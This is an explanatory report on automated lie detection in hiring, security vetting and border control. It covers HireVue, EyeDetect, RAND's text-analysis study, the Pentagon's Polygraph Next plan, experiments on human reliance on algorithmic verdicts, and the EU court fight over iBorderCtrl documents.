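Voice stress analysis is still in use in the United States, but it is difficult to say how widely because there is no current public list of the forces that use it. Criminal Legal News' *Guilty Voice*, published in March 2025, reports that police agencies and prison systems nationwide have used the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), despite its lack of recognised scientific merit. The most common figure, more than 1,400 American agencies, comes from CVSA's manufacturer and is almost two decades old.

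## How is honesty judged by software in hiring and staff vetting?

The best-known hiring software scores applicants' skills and character, not whether a particular answer is true. US defence agencies have tested dedicated lie detectors for vetting their own staff, and the little public information about the results is not encouraging. The agencies now want funding for a system that would take readings without touching the person.

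### How HireVue scored interviews

HireVue, an American company, supplies video interviews to many large employers. In the recorded version, an applicant answers a fixed set of questions on webcam with no interviewer present, and software can then score the recording.

One account of the scoring comes from a lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS. In the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Brendan Baker argues that his HireVue interview was an illegal lie detector test. He had applied for a supply-chain job at CVS around January 2021 and was not hired. The complaint contains only one side's allegations, and HireVue does not answer them in the case because it is not a defendant.

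Baker alleges that HireVue sent the videos to Affectiva, a company whose software infers emotions from faces and voices. Affectiva labelled facial movements using a coding system developed by Ekman, the psychologist who popularised the idea of microexpressions. It turned these labels into measures of emotions such as joy, anger, fear and contempt. It also tracked smiles, smirks, attention and how positive or negative the person's experience seemed to be.

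According to Baker, HireVue combined such measures with the applicant's intonation, eye contact and apparent enthusiasm. The employer then received an "employability" score or a report on separate competencies. The criteria were often based on the employer's view of what makes a top performer.

Some of Baker's sources for the Affectiva measures are old, including a slide presentation from 2016, about five years before he applied. The measures also rely on the weak link between faces and emotions that Barrett and colleagues described, and even real anger in an interview is poor evidence of how someone will do the job.

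### What HireVue claimed about honesty

Baker relies heavily on HireVue's own words to argue that the interview was a lie detector. A company blog post promoted video interviewing as a way to "scale your lie detection, screen out embellishers" and find people who fit the role. HireVue described a competency called "Conscientiousness & Responsibility" as including "an innate sense of integrity and honor". One of its patents listed honesty and integrity among more than 20 qualities that an interview might assess.

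None of these three quotations shows that the software labelled any answer true or false. The competency description is the most relevant, because it ties integrity to something HireVue offered to measure. The blog post is marketing, and it could mean that recruiters who watch more videos will catch more exaggeration themselves. A patent describes what a system could do, and this one mainly concerns choosing and checking interview questions.

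Some of the interview questions Baker lists are about honesty, such as "Tell me about a time that you acted with integrity" and a question about what the applicant would do about a co-worker who falsified reports. Such questions reward people who can talk well about integrity, and a practised liar may do that better than an honest person who has never needed to describe their own honesty.

### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

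HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. It said its language analysis had improved so much that facial data now added little to its predictions. Criticism may also have played a part. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company.

HireVue's explanation fits the research on lie detection, in which words are more informative than faces. It also means that HireVue had scored applicants partly on their faces, using a component it later found it did not need.

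Baker applied around the time of the announcement, so it is unclear whether any software analyzed his face. Even without facial analysis, an integrity score based on an applicant's words is still an inference about character and needs its own evidence.

### Lying, poor character and cheating

A claim that software can "detect dishonesty" in an interview might mean that the software detects a lie in an answer, measures a lasting trait such as integrity, or catches someone getting forbidden help. Evidence that it can do one of these is almost no evidence that it can do the others.

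A lie detector used in hiring has to judge whether an applicant believes her own answer, such as a claim that she managed a team of ten. Twyman, Pentland and Spitzley (2018) built a prototype for this purpose, described in *Deception Detection in Online Automated Job Interviews*. The prototype recorded video responses to structured questions and converted the applicant's behaviour into indicators of truthfulness. They tested it in a simulated job interview and called the result evidence of the concept's potential. They described the paper as research in progress.

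To sell such a product responsibly, a vendor would need to test it on real applicants' answers, then check those answers against payroll records, degree certificates or former managers. The vendor would also need to separate lies from honest mistakes and report how many truthful applicants the software flagged. But an employer with access to the same sources can check a claim without the software. The software would be most useful for claims that can't be checked, but its accuracy on those claims can't be tested.

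An integrity score is meant to measure a lasting trait and predict conduct at work. The evidence for it would be a link between applicants' scores and what they later did, such as stealing or falsifying records. The score should also stay fairly stable if the same person is interviewed again a month later. The link to later conduct is hard to test because researchers can follow only the applicants who were hired and see only the misconduct that someone discovered.

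Even with a useful score, an employer would turn away many people who would have behaved well. Suppose ten of 200 applicants would go on to falsify records, and the employer rejects the 40 with the lowest scores. If those 40 include five of the ten, the score is much better than chance, which would catch two on average. Yet 35 of the 40 rejected applicants would not have falsified records. They may also have told the truth throughout the interview, so it would be wrong to say they failed a lie detector.

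**Detecting cheating.** An applicant may read out an answer written by a chatbot, get whispered help from someone off camera or send another person in their place. Researchers can stage these events and compare the software's alerts with a full recording of the room and the screen, so evidence is easier to obtain than for lying or integrity. False positives remain a problem because people look away from the camera to think, and someone with a disability or a second monitor may do so often. Applicants can also cheat while saying only true things about themselves.

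Interview platforms have had more reason to sell cheating checks since language models became able to draft answers during a live conversation. Employers who buy these checks should not treat an alert about wandering eyes as evidence of lying. Conversely, a lie detector that uses gaze may mistake reading from notes for lying.

### EyeDetect

EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, is sold openly as a lie detector. A person answers questions on a screen while a high-speed infrared camera records small changes in pupil size and eye movement. An algorithm turns these measurements into a credibility score, without a human examiner. The theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth.

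Employers have used EyeDetect mostly outside the United States, probably in part because federal law bars most private American employers from giving lie detector tests. Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019) reported that FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico had used it to screen out drivers with criminal histories. The credit agency Experian tested staff in Colombia to check that they were not altering its database to get loans for relatives. Converus says police forces in the United States have used EyeDetect in hiring.

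The company claims 90% accuracy for EyeDetect+, a version that adds polygraph measures such as heart rate. If that figure applied equally to liars and truthful people, screening a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies would flag nine of the spies and 999 innocent employees, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be spies.

The claim is open to doubt. The Intercept quotes a member of Converus's own advisory board as saying in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect because the database was still fairly small and came mostly from one laboratory. He wanted other researchers to replicate the results before he used it in the field.

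Russ Warner, then speaking for Converus, replied to such doubts by citing a study of more than 300 people that found no significant difference between eye measurements in the laboratory and in the field. This is the right sort of comparison, but it provides only limited reassurance. If the study had 150 people in each setting, a drop in accuracy from 85% to 77% could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Similar eye measurements also don't guarantee similar accuracy, because accuracy depends on how well the measurements separate liars from truthful people in each setting.

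Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University who studies lie detection, says that lying does not always take more mental effort than telling the truth. If you were asked what you did exactly a year ago, for example, you might find it easier to make something up than to remember. He still considers measuring mental effort a reasonable alternative to measuring arousal.

Warner argued that critics misunderstand correlation, because without some link between bodily changes and lying, no test could tell liars from truthful people. He is right that a test can beat chance even if the link is imperfect. But the test would tend to flag the honest person in Meijer's example, and security questionnaires include many questions about distant events, such as foreign contacts and past drug use.

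### EyeDetect in the Defense Department

FAS reported in 2007 that the Defense Department had widened its polygraph programme that year to include other ways of detecting deception. Warner told The Intercept that federal rules still allowed agencies to use only the polygraph for credibility assessment. Converus spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying intelligence and defence agencies, and Warner said the effort focused on changing those rules.

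Research on detecting deception from eye movements went ahead without a change. The National Center for Credibility Assessment, which trains federal polygraph examiners and evaluates new techniques, ran the research. The centre is part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces the project through budget documents.

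By 2022 the centre was testing EyeDetect at the Defense Intelligence Agency on staff undergoing specialised training. The results were mixed. The centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a decision algorithm that the government would own. Biometric Update takes this as a sign that officials meant to adopt the technology in the long run.

That is one possible reading, but a laboratory might also write a new algorithm because the existing one had not worked well enough. Government ownership is an advantage in either case, because officials can inspect and retest the algorithm without the vendor's permission. However, Converus's accuracy figures would no longer apply, because the new algorithm would score the same camera recordings differently.

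A University of Maryland research laboratory then led field trials. HigherGov's *Insider Threat*, a summary of the budget text, lists Texas A&M University and the University of South Carolina as partners. The plan was to test a version of EyeDetect covering several issues, with questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border, on a different population from the one in Oak Ridge's studies. This design is sensible because detectors often do worse on people and topics they were not developed on.

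The studies differ in how independent they are:

| Who did the work | What they studied | Relation to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Converus and its scientists | EyeDetect's accuracy, and laboratory and field measurements | They sell it |
| Defense Intelligence Agency tests | EyeDetect on staff in training | Independent of the vendor |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | A new algorithm based on machine learning | Independent of the vendor, but it built the algorithm |
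| University of Maryland and partner universities | EyeDetect in field conditions | Independent of the vendor |

The university trials could be the most informative if the researchers can establish who lied and DCSA publishes the results. A DCSA spokesperson told Biometric Update that the agency expected to give its findings to "decision makers", which does not commit it to publishing them.

DCSA has described its evaluation as a response to a requirement from Congress. Budget figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2023) support this, showing that Congress added $3 million specifically for this work in 2022 and another $3 million in 2023. Neither Biometric Update nor the budget tables name a sponsor for the additions. The funding shows that someone in Congress wanted the technology studied, but it is not evidence that the agency had found it promising.

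Biometric Update also suggests that eye-based lie detection is being absorbed into a larger system for monitoring staff, because DCSA moved nearly $8 million to that system from the budget line that had funded the eye research. The evidence for this is thin, because the two programmes had shared that budget line and eye research accounted for only $3 million of its $12.4 million in 2023. Much of the transferred money may therefore never have been meant for EyeDetect. The 2026 budget documents mention further data collection in the field but no new funding.

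Existing rules are a more definite obstacle. As of 2025, the directives governing security clearances did not authorise officials to use eye measurements or credibility scores as evidence. The government issued a separate directive when it wanted to use social media in background checks, but it had issued none for bodily measurements.

DCSA also has a better way of finding some of the same problems. It now checks criminal and other records continuously instead of reinvestigating people every five or ten years. An analyst can see a Friday arrest on Monday. The agency says it learns of potentially damaging information about people with a secret clearance roughly seven years sooner than before. Employees can see an arrest record and dispute it if it is wrong or irrelevant, but a high reading for mental effort gives them nothing comparable to dispute.

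### RAND's test of words in background interviews

Background investigators spend much of their time interviewing applicants and people who know them. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of US government vetting, paid the research organisation RAND to test whether software could help by analysing what interviewees say. ASIS International's *Sweet Little Lies* describes the experiment, which RAND published in October 2022.

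The researchers recruited 103 people to read about Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of classified documents, either in a news report or in a memo marked as sensitive. The researchers told 58 participants to lie about what they had read and 45 to tell the truth. Former FBI agents then interviewed them by video or text chat, asking them to recall everything, describe what they had seen and heard, and explain how the story made them feel.

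Software transcribed the video interviews, and people corrected the transcripts. RAND trained several models on the text:

- Counting common words gave the best accuracy, at 76%.
- A word-counting model for chat and video transcripts reached 72%.
- Sorting words into categories, such as uncertainty or references to oneself, reached 64%.
- Measures such as speaking pace and word length reached 63%.

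The weakest model was barely more accurate than calling everyone a liar, which would have been right 56% of the time. If the best score covers all 103 people, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 68% to 84%. The score is close to the average for text-based detectors in the meta-analysis described earlier, which makes it believable, at least for this laboratory task.

The word cues that distinguished liars in RAND's study may not hold in other settings. Truth tellers used "I" more often and liars used "you" more, but RAND acknowledged that other studies had found liars using "you" less. A model that learned RAND's pattern would therefore be misled by this cue where the opposite held. Retelling a story you have recently read is also very different from answering questions about your own debts or foreign relatives when your career may depend on the answers.

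When the researchers trained separate models for men and women, the models for men were more accurate. All the interviewers were men, so the study cannot show whether women generally use different words from men when they lie or only speak differently to male interviewers. Either possibility matters for clearances, because about a quarter of applicants are women and most investigators are men.

RAND recommended that the government test word-counting models on real interview data and check them for bias by race, gender and age, which is a proportionate response to a promising small study. RAND also suggested exploring video and chat as alternatives to in-person interviews, because deception was about as detectable over video as over chat. The experiment included no in-person interviews, so it does not show what investigators would lose by giving them up.

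Marek Posard, one of the researchers, said that "the old system should not be scrapped". He envisaged software analyzing an initial chat or video interview and a human investigator following up anything it flagged. This could save time in a process that took about 81 days, if the flags were accurate enough. The reported accuracy does not show whether they would be, because it does not separate truths flagged as lies from lies that were missed.

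### The request for Polygraph Next

In its 2027 budget request, DCSA asked for $30.3 million over five years to develop a successor to the polygraph, called Polygraph Next or Polygraph+. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency wants $6.42 million in the first year and $5.65 million to $6.45 million in each of the next four. Congress had not approved the request as of 25 September 2026, six days before the 2027 budget year began.

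The programme's two main technical parts are standoff sensing, which means measuring the body without attaching anything to it, and automated scoring, which would use machine learning to interpret the measurements and help an examiner reach a decision. DCSA also plans cloud storage and data analysis tools to refine the software. It intends to use the results to vet staff, including prospective employees, and to detect insider threats, meaning people who might misuse their access.

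In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, chose two companies to build prototypes for contactless sensing. Presage Technologies says it can measure a person's pulse and breathing with only an ordinary camera. Altec Research's prototype tracks head movements, facial skin temperature and pore activity. DCSA has not disclosed which technologies Polygraph Next would use.

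The US Army once tried to develop a similar tool, a remote lie detector called RED-FLAG (The Intercept, 2015). A drawing in its 2009 patent showed how equipment hidden in another room could monitor the pores of people who did not know they were being tested. The project never got past development, and an Army spokesperson did not explain why. Another Pentagon office later gave a private company nearly $100,000 to build on it.

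#### The case for replacing the polygraph

DCSA says it wants to make credibility assessment more accurate and reliable. The federal government gives tens of thousands of polygraph tests a year to screen employees, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, and the technology has barely changed since the 1920s. If the government keeps testing people on that scale, research into better methods is easier to defend than leaving the test as it is.

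Automated scoring is the more promising part. Rumours about a suspect can influence an examiner but not software that receives only the recordings, and the software would score the same recording the same way every time. But it needs labelled recordings for training. Proven spies are rare, so most labels would probably have to come from confessions or examiners' earlier decisions. Software trained on those decisions would reproduce the examiners' mistakes along with their skill.

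Contactless sensing offers less, because even if a camera measured heart rate perfectly, an examiner would still have to work out why the person's heart was racing. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined several remote techniques, including radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of heartbeats. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) reports that JASON found most of them unproven for detecting deception and none mature. Testing at a distance might be quicker and more comfortable, but it would also let examiners test people without telling them.

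#### What the critics say

Experts interviewed by MIT Technology Review were sceptical. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University said that people who know how a lie detector works can beat it. This objection is especially serious in counterintelligence, where the people it is most important to catch may have had professional training. Kyri Kotsoglou of Northumbria Law School called the project a misguided attempt to reduce something complex to something tangible.

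Marion Oswald, a professor of law, feared that new detectors would serve more as a psychological prop than a scientific tool. She linked the project to the administration's concern about leaks and loyalty. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported on a leak investigation three weeks before news of the budget request spread.

The polygraph suits leak hunts better than general screening because a leak is a known event. The American Polygraph Association puts the accuracy of single-event tests at 89%. If that rate held for both liars and truthful people, and exactly one of 50 people tested was the source, the test would still flag about five innocent people on average and would miss the leaker about one time in nine. If the source was not among the 50, every flag would be wrong.

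Some of the polygraph's practical value may not depend on accuracy. Meijer and Leonard Saxe, a social psychologist at Brandeis University, told The Intercept that the threat of a test can prompt people to confess beforehand and discourage dishonest applicants from applying. This probably best explains why agencies still use the polygraph, but it is a poor argument for spending $30.3 million on better measurements, because a cheaper prop might work as well. JASON made the same point about voice stress analysis, joking that a cardboard box covered in foil would cost far less and could also persuade people that a lie detector was present.

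### What the agency has ruled out

As of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that such tools lacked scientific support, would compound errors and might violate civil liberties. The scope of the Pentagon's work became less clear in the autumn.

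Errors could compound if software misheard a word and a second program treated that word as a sign of lying. The investigator would see only the final score. In RAND's experiment, people corrected the transcripts, but an agency that wanted to save time might skip that step.

When Defense News asked about these criticisms, DCSA replied in a statement that the outlet published on 5 October. The agency said that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort does not include generative AI, large language models, facial expression coding, microexpression analysis or "vocal analyses". This excludes some of the methods with the weakest evidence, notably reading emotions from the face.

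DCSA did not address other models mentioned in the slides, which researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. Its statement does not rule out a program like RAND's, which counts words in a transcript, because such a program is not a large language model and, on a narrow reading, does not analyse the voice. The exclusions also cover only active research on modernising the polygraph and do not mention eye tracking. DCSA said it would keep monitoring the excluded technologies in case they prove useful later.

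## How do people act on a machine's verdict?

In experiments, people who see an automated lie detector's verdict have generally done no better than the detector alone, and often worse. They discount many of its accusations but are poor at telling which ones are wrong. When they know nothing about a tool's quality, they may also follow a bad one too readily. These findings cast doubt on the usual defence of automated lie detection, that the software only advises and a person decides. iBorderCtrl left the final decision to a border guard, detectives never had to follow VeriPol's score, and the Pentagon's planned successor to the polygraph would help an examiner decide.

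### What a human check requires

A reviewer can protect people from the software's mistakes only if they can judge its output, which requires knowing how often it is wrong. They also need other evidence about the person, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to disagree with the software.

The deployments described earlier met these conditions unevenly. The guards who tried the TRESSPASS interview tool did not know its error rate, and officers at busy crossings have only seconds for each traveller. A recruiter who receives little more than an interview score has almost nothing to check it against. VeriPol came closest to meeting the conditions, because detectives could question the complainant, look for the stolen property and ignore the software, which many did.

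A guard with the formal authority to overrule a machine's flag may still not feel free to do so. A guard who ignores a flag and lets a smuggler through may have to explain why they disregarded a recorded warning, while one who delays an honest traveller for half an hour will probably never hear about it again. Following the flag is therefore safer for the guard, even when the flag is wrong.

### An experiment on accusing strangers

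*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how a lie detector changes people's willingness to accuse. The researchers recruited 986 people online to write truthfully about something they planned to do the next weekend. Each person then wrote a false statement about somebody else's plan, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed it. After removing poor entries, the researchers used the remaining 1,536 statements to train and test a BERT language model. The model correctly classified 66.86% of statements outside its training data. It recognised 80.78% of the lies but only 52.94% of the truthful statements.

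Another 2,040 people, all Americans, each judged one statement. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four groups. The first group had no algorithm, the second automatically saw its prediction, and the third could buy the prediction for £0.05. The fourth received the same offer as the third, but anyone who accepted it got a refund and no prediction. This let the researchers test whether people who want a lie detector are more suspicious to begin with.

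The counts in the last two columns follow from the percentages that von Schenk and colleagues published:

| Group | Judges who accused | Correct decisions | Lies caught (of 255) | Truthful authors accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.22% | 46.47% | 40 | 58 |
| Prediction shown to all | 30.39% | 56.47% | 94 | 61 |
| Prediction for sale | 31.76% | 50.78% | 83 | 79 |
| Prediction offered but withheld | 23.14% | 48.43% | 55 | 63 |
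| Algorithm alone | 63.92% | 66.86% | 206 | 120 |

Without the algorithm, fewer than one judge in five made an accusation, although half the statements were lies. Judges who automatically saw the prediction accepted 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. Where the prediction was for sale, 31% of judges bought it, and 85% of these buyers made an accusation when the algorithm predicted a lie.

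Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that buyers are not inherently more likely to accuse. In the group that never received predictions, 28% of those who asked for one accused the author, compared with 21% of the rest. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, so buyers may be somewhat more suspicious, but the gap is much too small to explain why 58% of buyers who received a prediction made an accusation.

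One explanation the researchers offer is that an algorithm lets people shift responsibility for an accusation, but their survey gives this limited support. How guilty judges expected to feel about a false accusation did not predict whether they asked for the algorithm's help, but believing that it outperformed the average person did.

The judges who automatically saw the prediction accused about half as many truthful authors as the algorithm would have, but they also caught fewer than half as many lies. Discarding half of the algorithm's accusations at random would have had almost the same result, leaving about 103 lies and 60 truthful statements flagged. The judges reduced the number of accusations but showed no sign of knowing which ones to reject.

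The participants were online volunteers reading harmless statements about weekend plans, with little money at stake. The researchers told them the algorithm was "state-of-the-art" but not how accurate it was. Police officers and border guards might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason for buyers to be wary of optional tools such as VeriPol, because the officers who choose to use one may be those most inclined to believe it.

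### When overruling the software makes things worse

*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that gave people more freedom to correct the machine. The researchers collected 1,640 true and false statements about plans for the coming week and trained software on most of them, using counts of words in different categories. The software classified 69% of the remaining statements correctly. They then had 586 people rate 325 of these statements on a scale from truthful to deceptive, and averaged about three ratings per statement.

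Without help, people were right 50% of the time. When they started from the software's score and could change it freely, they were right 51% of the time. When they could change it by no more than ten points out of 100, they were right 67% of the time.

In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, people mostly moved the software's scores towards "truthful", whether or not the statement was true. They cleared 76% of truth tellers, up from 60% for the software alone, but caught only 25% of liars, down from 76%. Kleinberg and Verschuere had good reason to expect people to help, because a reader might notice mistakes that word-counting software would miss, such as a supposed visitor to London planning to take the Tube from Stansted Airport, which is not on the Tube network.

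A small example shows what a reviewer has to do to improve on the software. Suppose the software judges 100 statements and gets 30 wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistakes as the software | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30 |
| Overturns half of all verdicts at random | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 50 |
| Has separate evidence, such as documents | 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 22 |

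A reviewer who is misled by the same nervous pauses as the software will agree with all its mistakes and correct none. To improve on the software, a reviewer must therefore make different mistakes, but this is not enough, because the random reviewer also makes different mistakes and adds 20 errors. If the software is 70% accurate, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn wrong verdicts at more than 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times the rate at which they overturn right ones.

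The people in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment did not come close to this ratio. When free to overrule the software, they reversed 51 of its 95 wrong verdicts (54%) and 114 of its 215 right ones (53%), so errors rose from 95 to 158.

People could have improved on the software's results, since those working without it correctly judged 55 of the 100 statements it got wrong. Always choosing correctly between the person's judgment and the software's would have given about 86% accuracy, but people had no reliable way to do this. Asking them to decide only the doubtful cases would not have helped either. On the 180 statements with the least certain scores, the software was right 62% of the time, and people who could overrule it were right 55% of the time.

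#### Does it help to know how good the software is?

Kleinberg and Verschuere did not tell people how accurate their software was, so perhaps people overruled it because they had no reason to trust it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Each of 373 participants judged ten statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, alongside the verdicts of a fictitious AI model. The researchers told half the participants that the model was 54% accurate and the other half that it was 89% accurate, and generated verdicts to match. Participants also saw a confidence level for each verdict.

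People relied more on the better model, but they still made its results worse. Performance is measured here by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The better model's AUC was 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The weaker model's was 0.54 alone and 0.57 after adjustment, which was not a statistically significant difference.

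Loconte and colleagues also report that people's judgments differed most from the model's confident verdicts, especially its confident accusations. This may partly reflect how they measured the difference. Someone who ignores the model and always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme score than from a moderate one. The loss of accuracy is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on this measure.

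Overconfidence may be part of the explanation. Even participants who knew the model was 89% accurate tended to rate their own performance as slightly better, and people who thought they were better than the model changed its scores more. But the participants had no financial incentive to be right, and 89% is well above the average accuracy of real text-based detectors.

Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others that found a similar pattern across many tasks. Combining people with AI tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The AI is usually better at detecting lies from text, at least when the person has only the same text to go on.

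### When people trust a bad tool

Over-reliance is the opposite failure. A reviewer who always follows the software leaves its error rate unchanged, however the procedure describes their role, while always ignoring it results in the error rate of an unaided person. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, complete reliance would have produced the most correct decisions but also the most false accusations, so neither habit is best for every purpose.

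*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when people do not know how accurate an AI adviser is. Participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. After guessing, they saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers chose sets of transcripts on which the AI had been right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

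Participants who did not know the AI's success rate expected it to be right about 60% of the time and switched to its answer about equally often whether it was good or bad. The worst AI lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points, but telling people its success rate prevented this loss. The best AI raised accuracy by about ten points whether or not people knew how good it was. Disclosure is therefore most useful when a tool is worse than its users expect, but vendors also have the least reason to disclose in that case.

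Over-reliance is especially harmful when a tool tends to judge people to be lying. MSUToday (2025) reports that in one study, AI personas asked to judge recordings of people correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so they called about 80% of truthful people liars. An accusation from such a system is almost worthless as evidence, but an official who sees only the high success rate on lies might take it seriously.

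#### Timing and explanations

A reviewer who sees a flag before meeting the person may no longer be an independent check. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025), people watched contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* promise to share a prize and predicted who would try to take it all. An algorithm had flagged four of the 20 videos, three of them correctly. Flags shown before the video strongly influenced people's predictions and improved their accuracy. Flags shown afterwards had much less influence and did not significantly improve accuracy.

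Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people who see the flag before making their own assessment look for evidence to support it. They recommend early flags to get good advice adopted, but the same tendency would make officers more likely to accept bad advice. iBorderCtrl would have produced its score before the guard met the traveller. Agencies could ask officers to record their own assessment first, although the experiment suggests that many would then discount the software even when it was right.

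Explanations might help reviewers recognise a bad verdict. In *Human-AI Collaboration for the Detection of Deceptive Speech*, Tutul, Chaspari and colleagues (2023) tested a system that used features such as pitch, loudness and word choice, and showed in a graph how much each contributed to its verdict. They had 37 students and graduates listen to 40 recorded answers, with help from either a better or a worse version of the system. The better version caught 16 of the 25 lies and the worse one caught nine. Both cleared nine of the 15 truthful answers.

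Participants trusted the two versions about equally and agreed with them about equally often, so the graphs did not noticeably help people recognise the worse one. But the study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference, and even the better version was right on only 25 of the 40 answers. Everyone saw explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have done worse without them.

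### Is the tool better than what officers do now?

Defenders of these systems can reply that unaided people, including professionals, are right only about 54% of the time, so a flawed tool may still improve on present practice. Von Schenk and colleagues' results support this argument. Showing everyone the prediction led judges to catch 54 more lies while accusing only three more truthful authors. When judges could choose to buy the prediction, they caught 43 more lies but accused 21 more truthful authors.

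Police and border officers already use more than a short text to judge whether someone is lying. A border guard can examine a passport and ask follow-up questions, and a detective can check whether a supposedly stolen phone is still in use. With this extra evidence, their mistakes can differ from the software's. A tool that distracts them from it could make decisions worse even if it detects lies better than their intuition does.

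Software can also repeat the same error about the same person. A traveller misjudged by one guard may meet a more perceptive guard next time, but software that misreads the traveller's habitual expression will probably do so at every crossing that uses it, and the guards there will all see a similar warning.

For a fair comparison, researchers would randomly assign some shifts or police stations to use the tool and others to work as usual, then check both groups' decisions against evidence that emerges later. Neither VeriPol's developers nor the border projects have published such a comparison. Researchers would also need to record each flag that officers overruled and investigate a sample of those cases to tell whether the officers were correcting the software's mistakes or merely ignoring some of its flags.

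## What have courts and older lie-detector laws decided?

Courts have rarely had to decide whether an automated lie detector works or whether using one is lawful. The EU's courts ruled on who may read the iBorderCtrl project's files, and most of the hiring cases in Massachusetts are about employers leaving a required notice off job applications. The firmest rules date from the polygraph era. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and courts in several countries do not admit polygraph results as evidence, but neither rule stops the police from using a detector to decide whom to question.

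### The fight over iBorderCtrl's files

In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, the campaigner who later recovered blacked-out passages from iBorderCtrl's papers, asked the European Commission for documents about the decision to authorise the project and for reports written during it. The request went to the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant.

Under a 2001 regulation, anyone in the EU can ask for documents held by its institutions without giving a reason. An institution may withhold material if its release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the institution must release the rest.

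REA refused access to 11 of 15 project documents, released parts of three and noted that one was already public, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the Italian text of the judgment. The 11 included technical designs, progress reports, the ethics adviser's first report, a paper on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, and a review of the relevant law across the EU. REA cited the commercial interests of the project's partners as a reason to withhold even the ethics and legal documents.

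Breyer sued in March 2019 and won part of his case in December 2021. REA had never answered his request for the authorisation documents. It argued that Breyer should have repeated that request in his follow-up letter, but the judges held that REA had a duty to examine everything he had asked for.

According to Patrick Breyer's *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research*, the court ruled that the public could see passages in the project reports about the reliability, ethics and legality of lie-detection technology in general. Passages about iBorderCtrl's own technology, including its legality, could stay secret. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in an informed debate about whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money. They did not think this outweighed the project partners' commercial interests, partly because EU research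 rules already required them to publish their results.

There is a reasonable case for protecting the partners, because companies may refuse to join public research, or may write less candid ethics reports, if competitors can get their technical plans by asking. But the dividing line makes iBorderCtrl harder to judge, because an assessment of this particular system may exist only in the project's files, while any academic can write about the ethics of reading faces. The court's trust in published results also looks optimistic in hindsight, since the project published no error rates from its border trials.

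Breyer appealed on the question of an overriding public interest. DeBandt's *Breyer Case* reports that the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, leaving the 2021 division in place.

Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* appeared on the day he lost his appeal. It is right that his suit brought many documents into the open, in full or in part, but that was the result of the 2021 judgment. In *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, quotes the lawyer Petra Molnar as saying that the 2021 ruling "highlights the risky nature of border tech experiments". The ruling was about access to documents, and the judges did not decide whether the lie detector was risky, accurate or lawful.

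The public has a right to know about taxpayer-funded research of this kind, and Breyer had used it to obtain documents, but commercial interests can limit it. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* makes the opposite error, reporting that the appeal judges dismissed the claim that the public has such a right.

Even if Breyer had won full access to all 15 documents, they might not have shown how well the lie detector worked. None of them reported the results of the pilots, and the project still had almost ten months to run when he requested them. The litigation took about four and a half years, and the project ended long before either ruling.

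Journalists met similar resistance over VeriPol in Spain. Civio complained to the country's transparency council, which reviews public bodies' refusals to release information, but the complaints have not produced the data that could show how often the tool was right.

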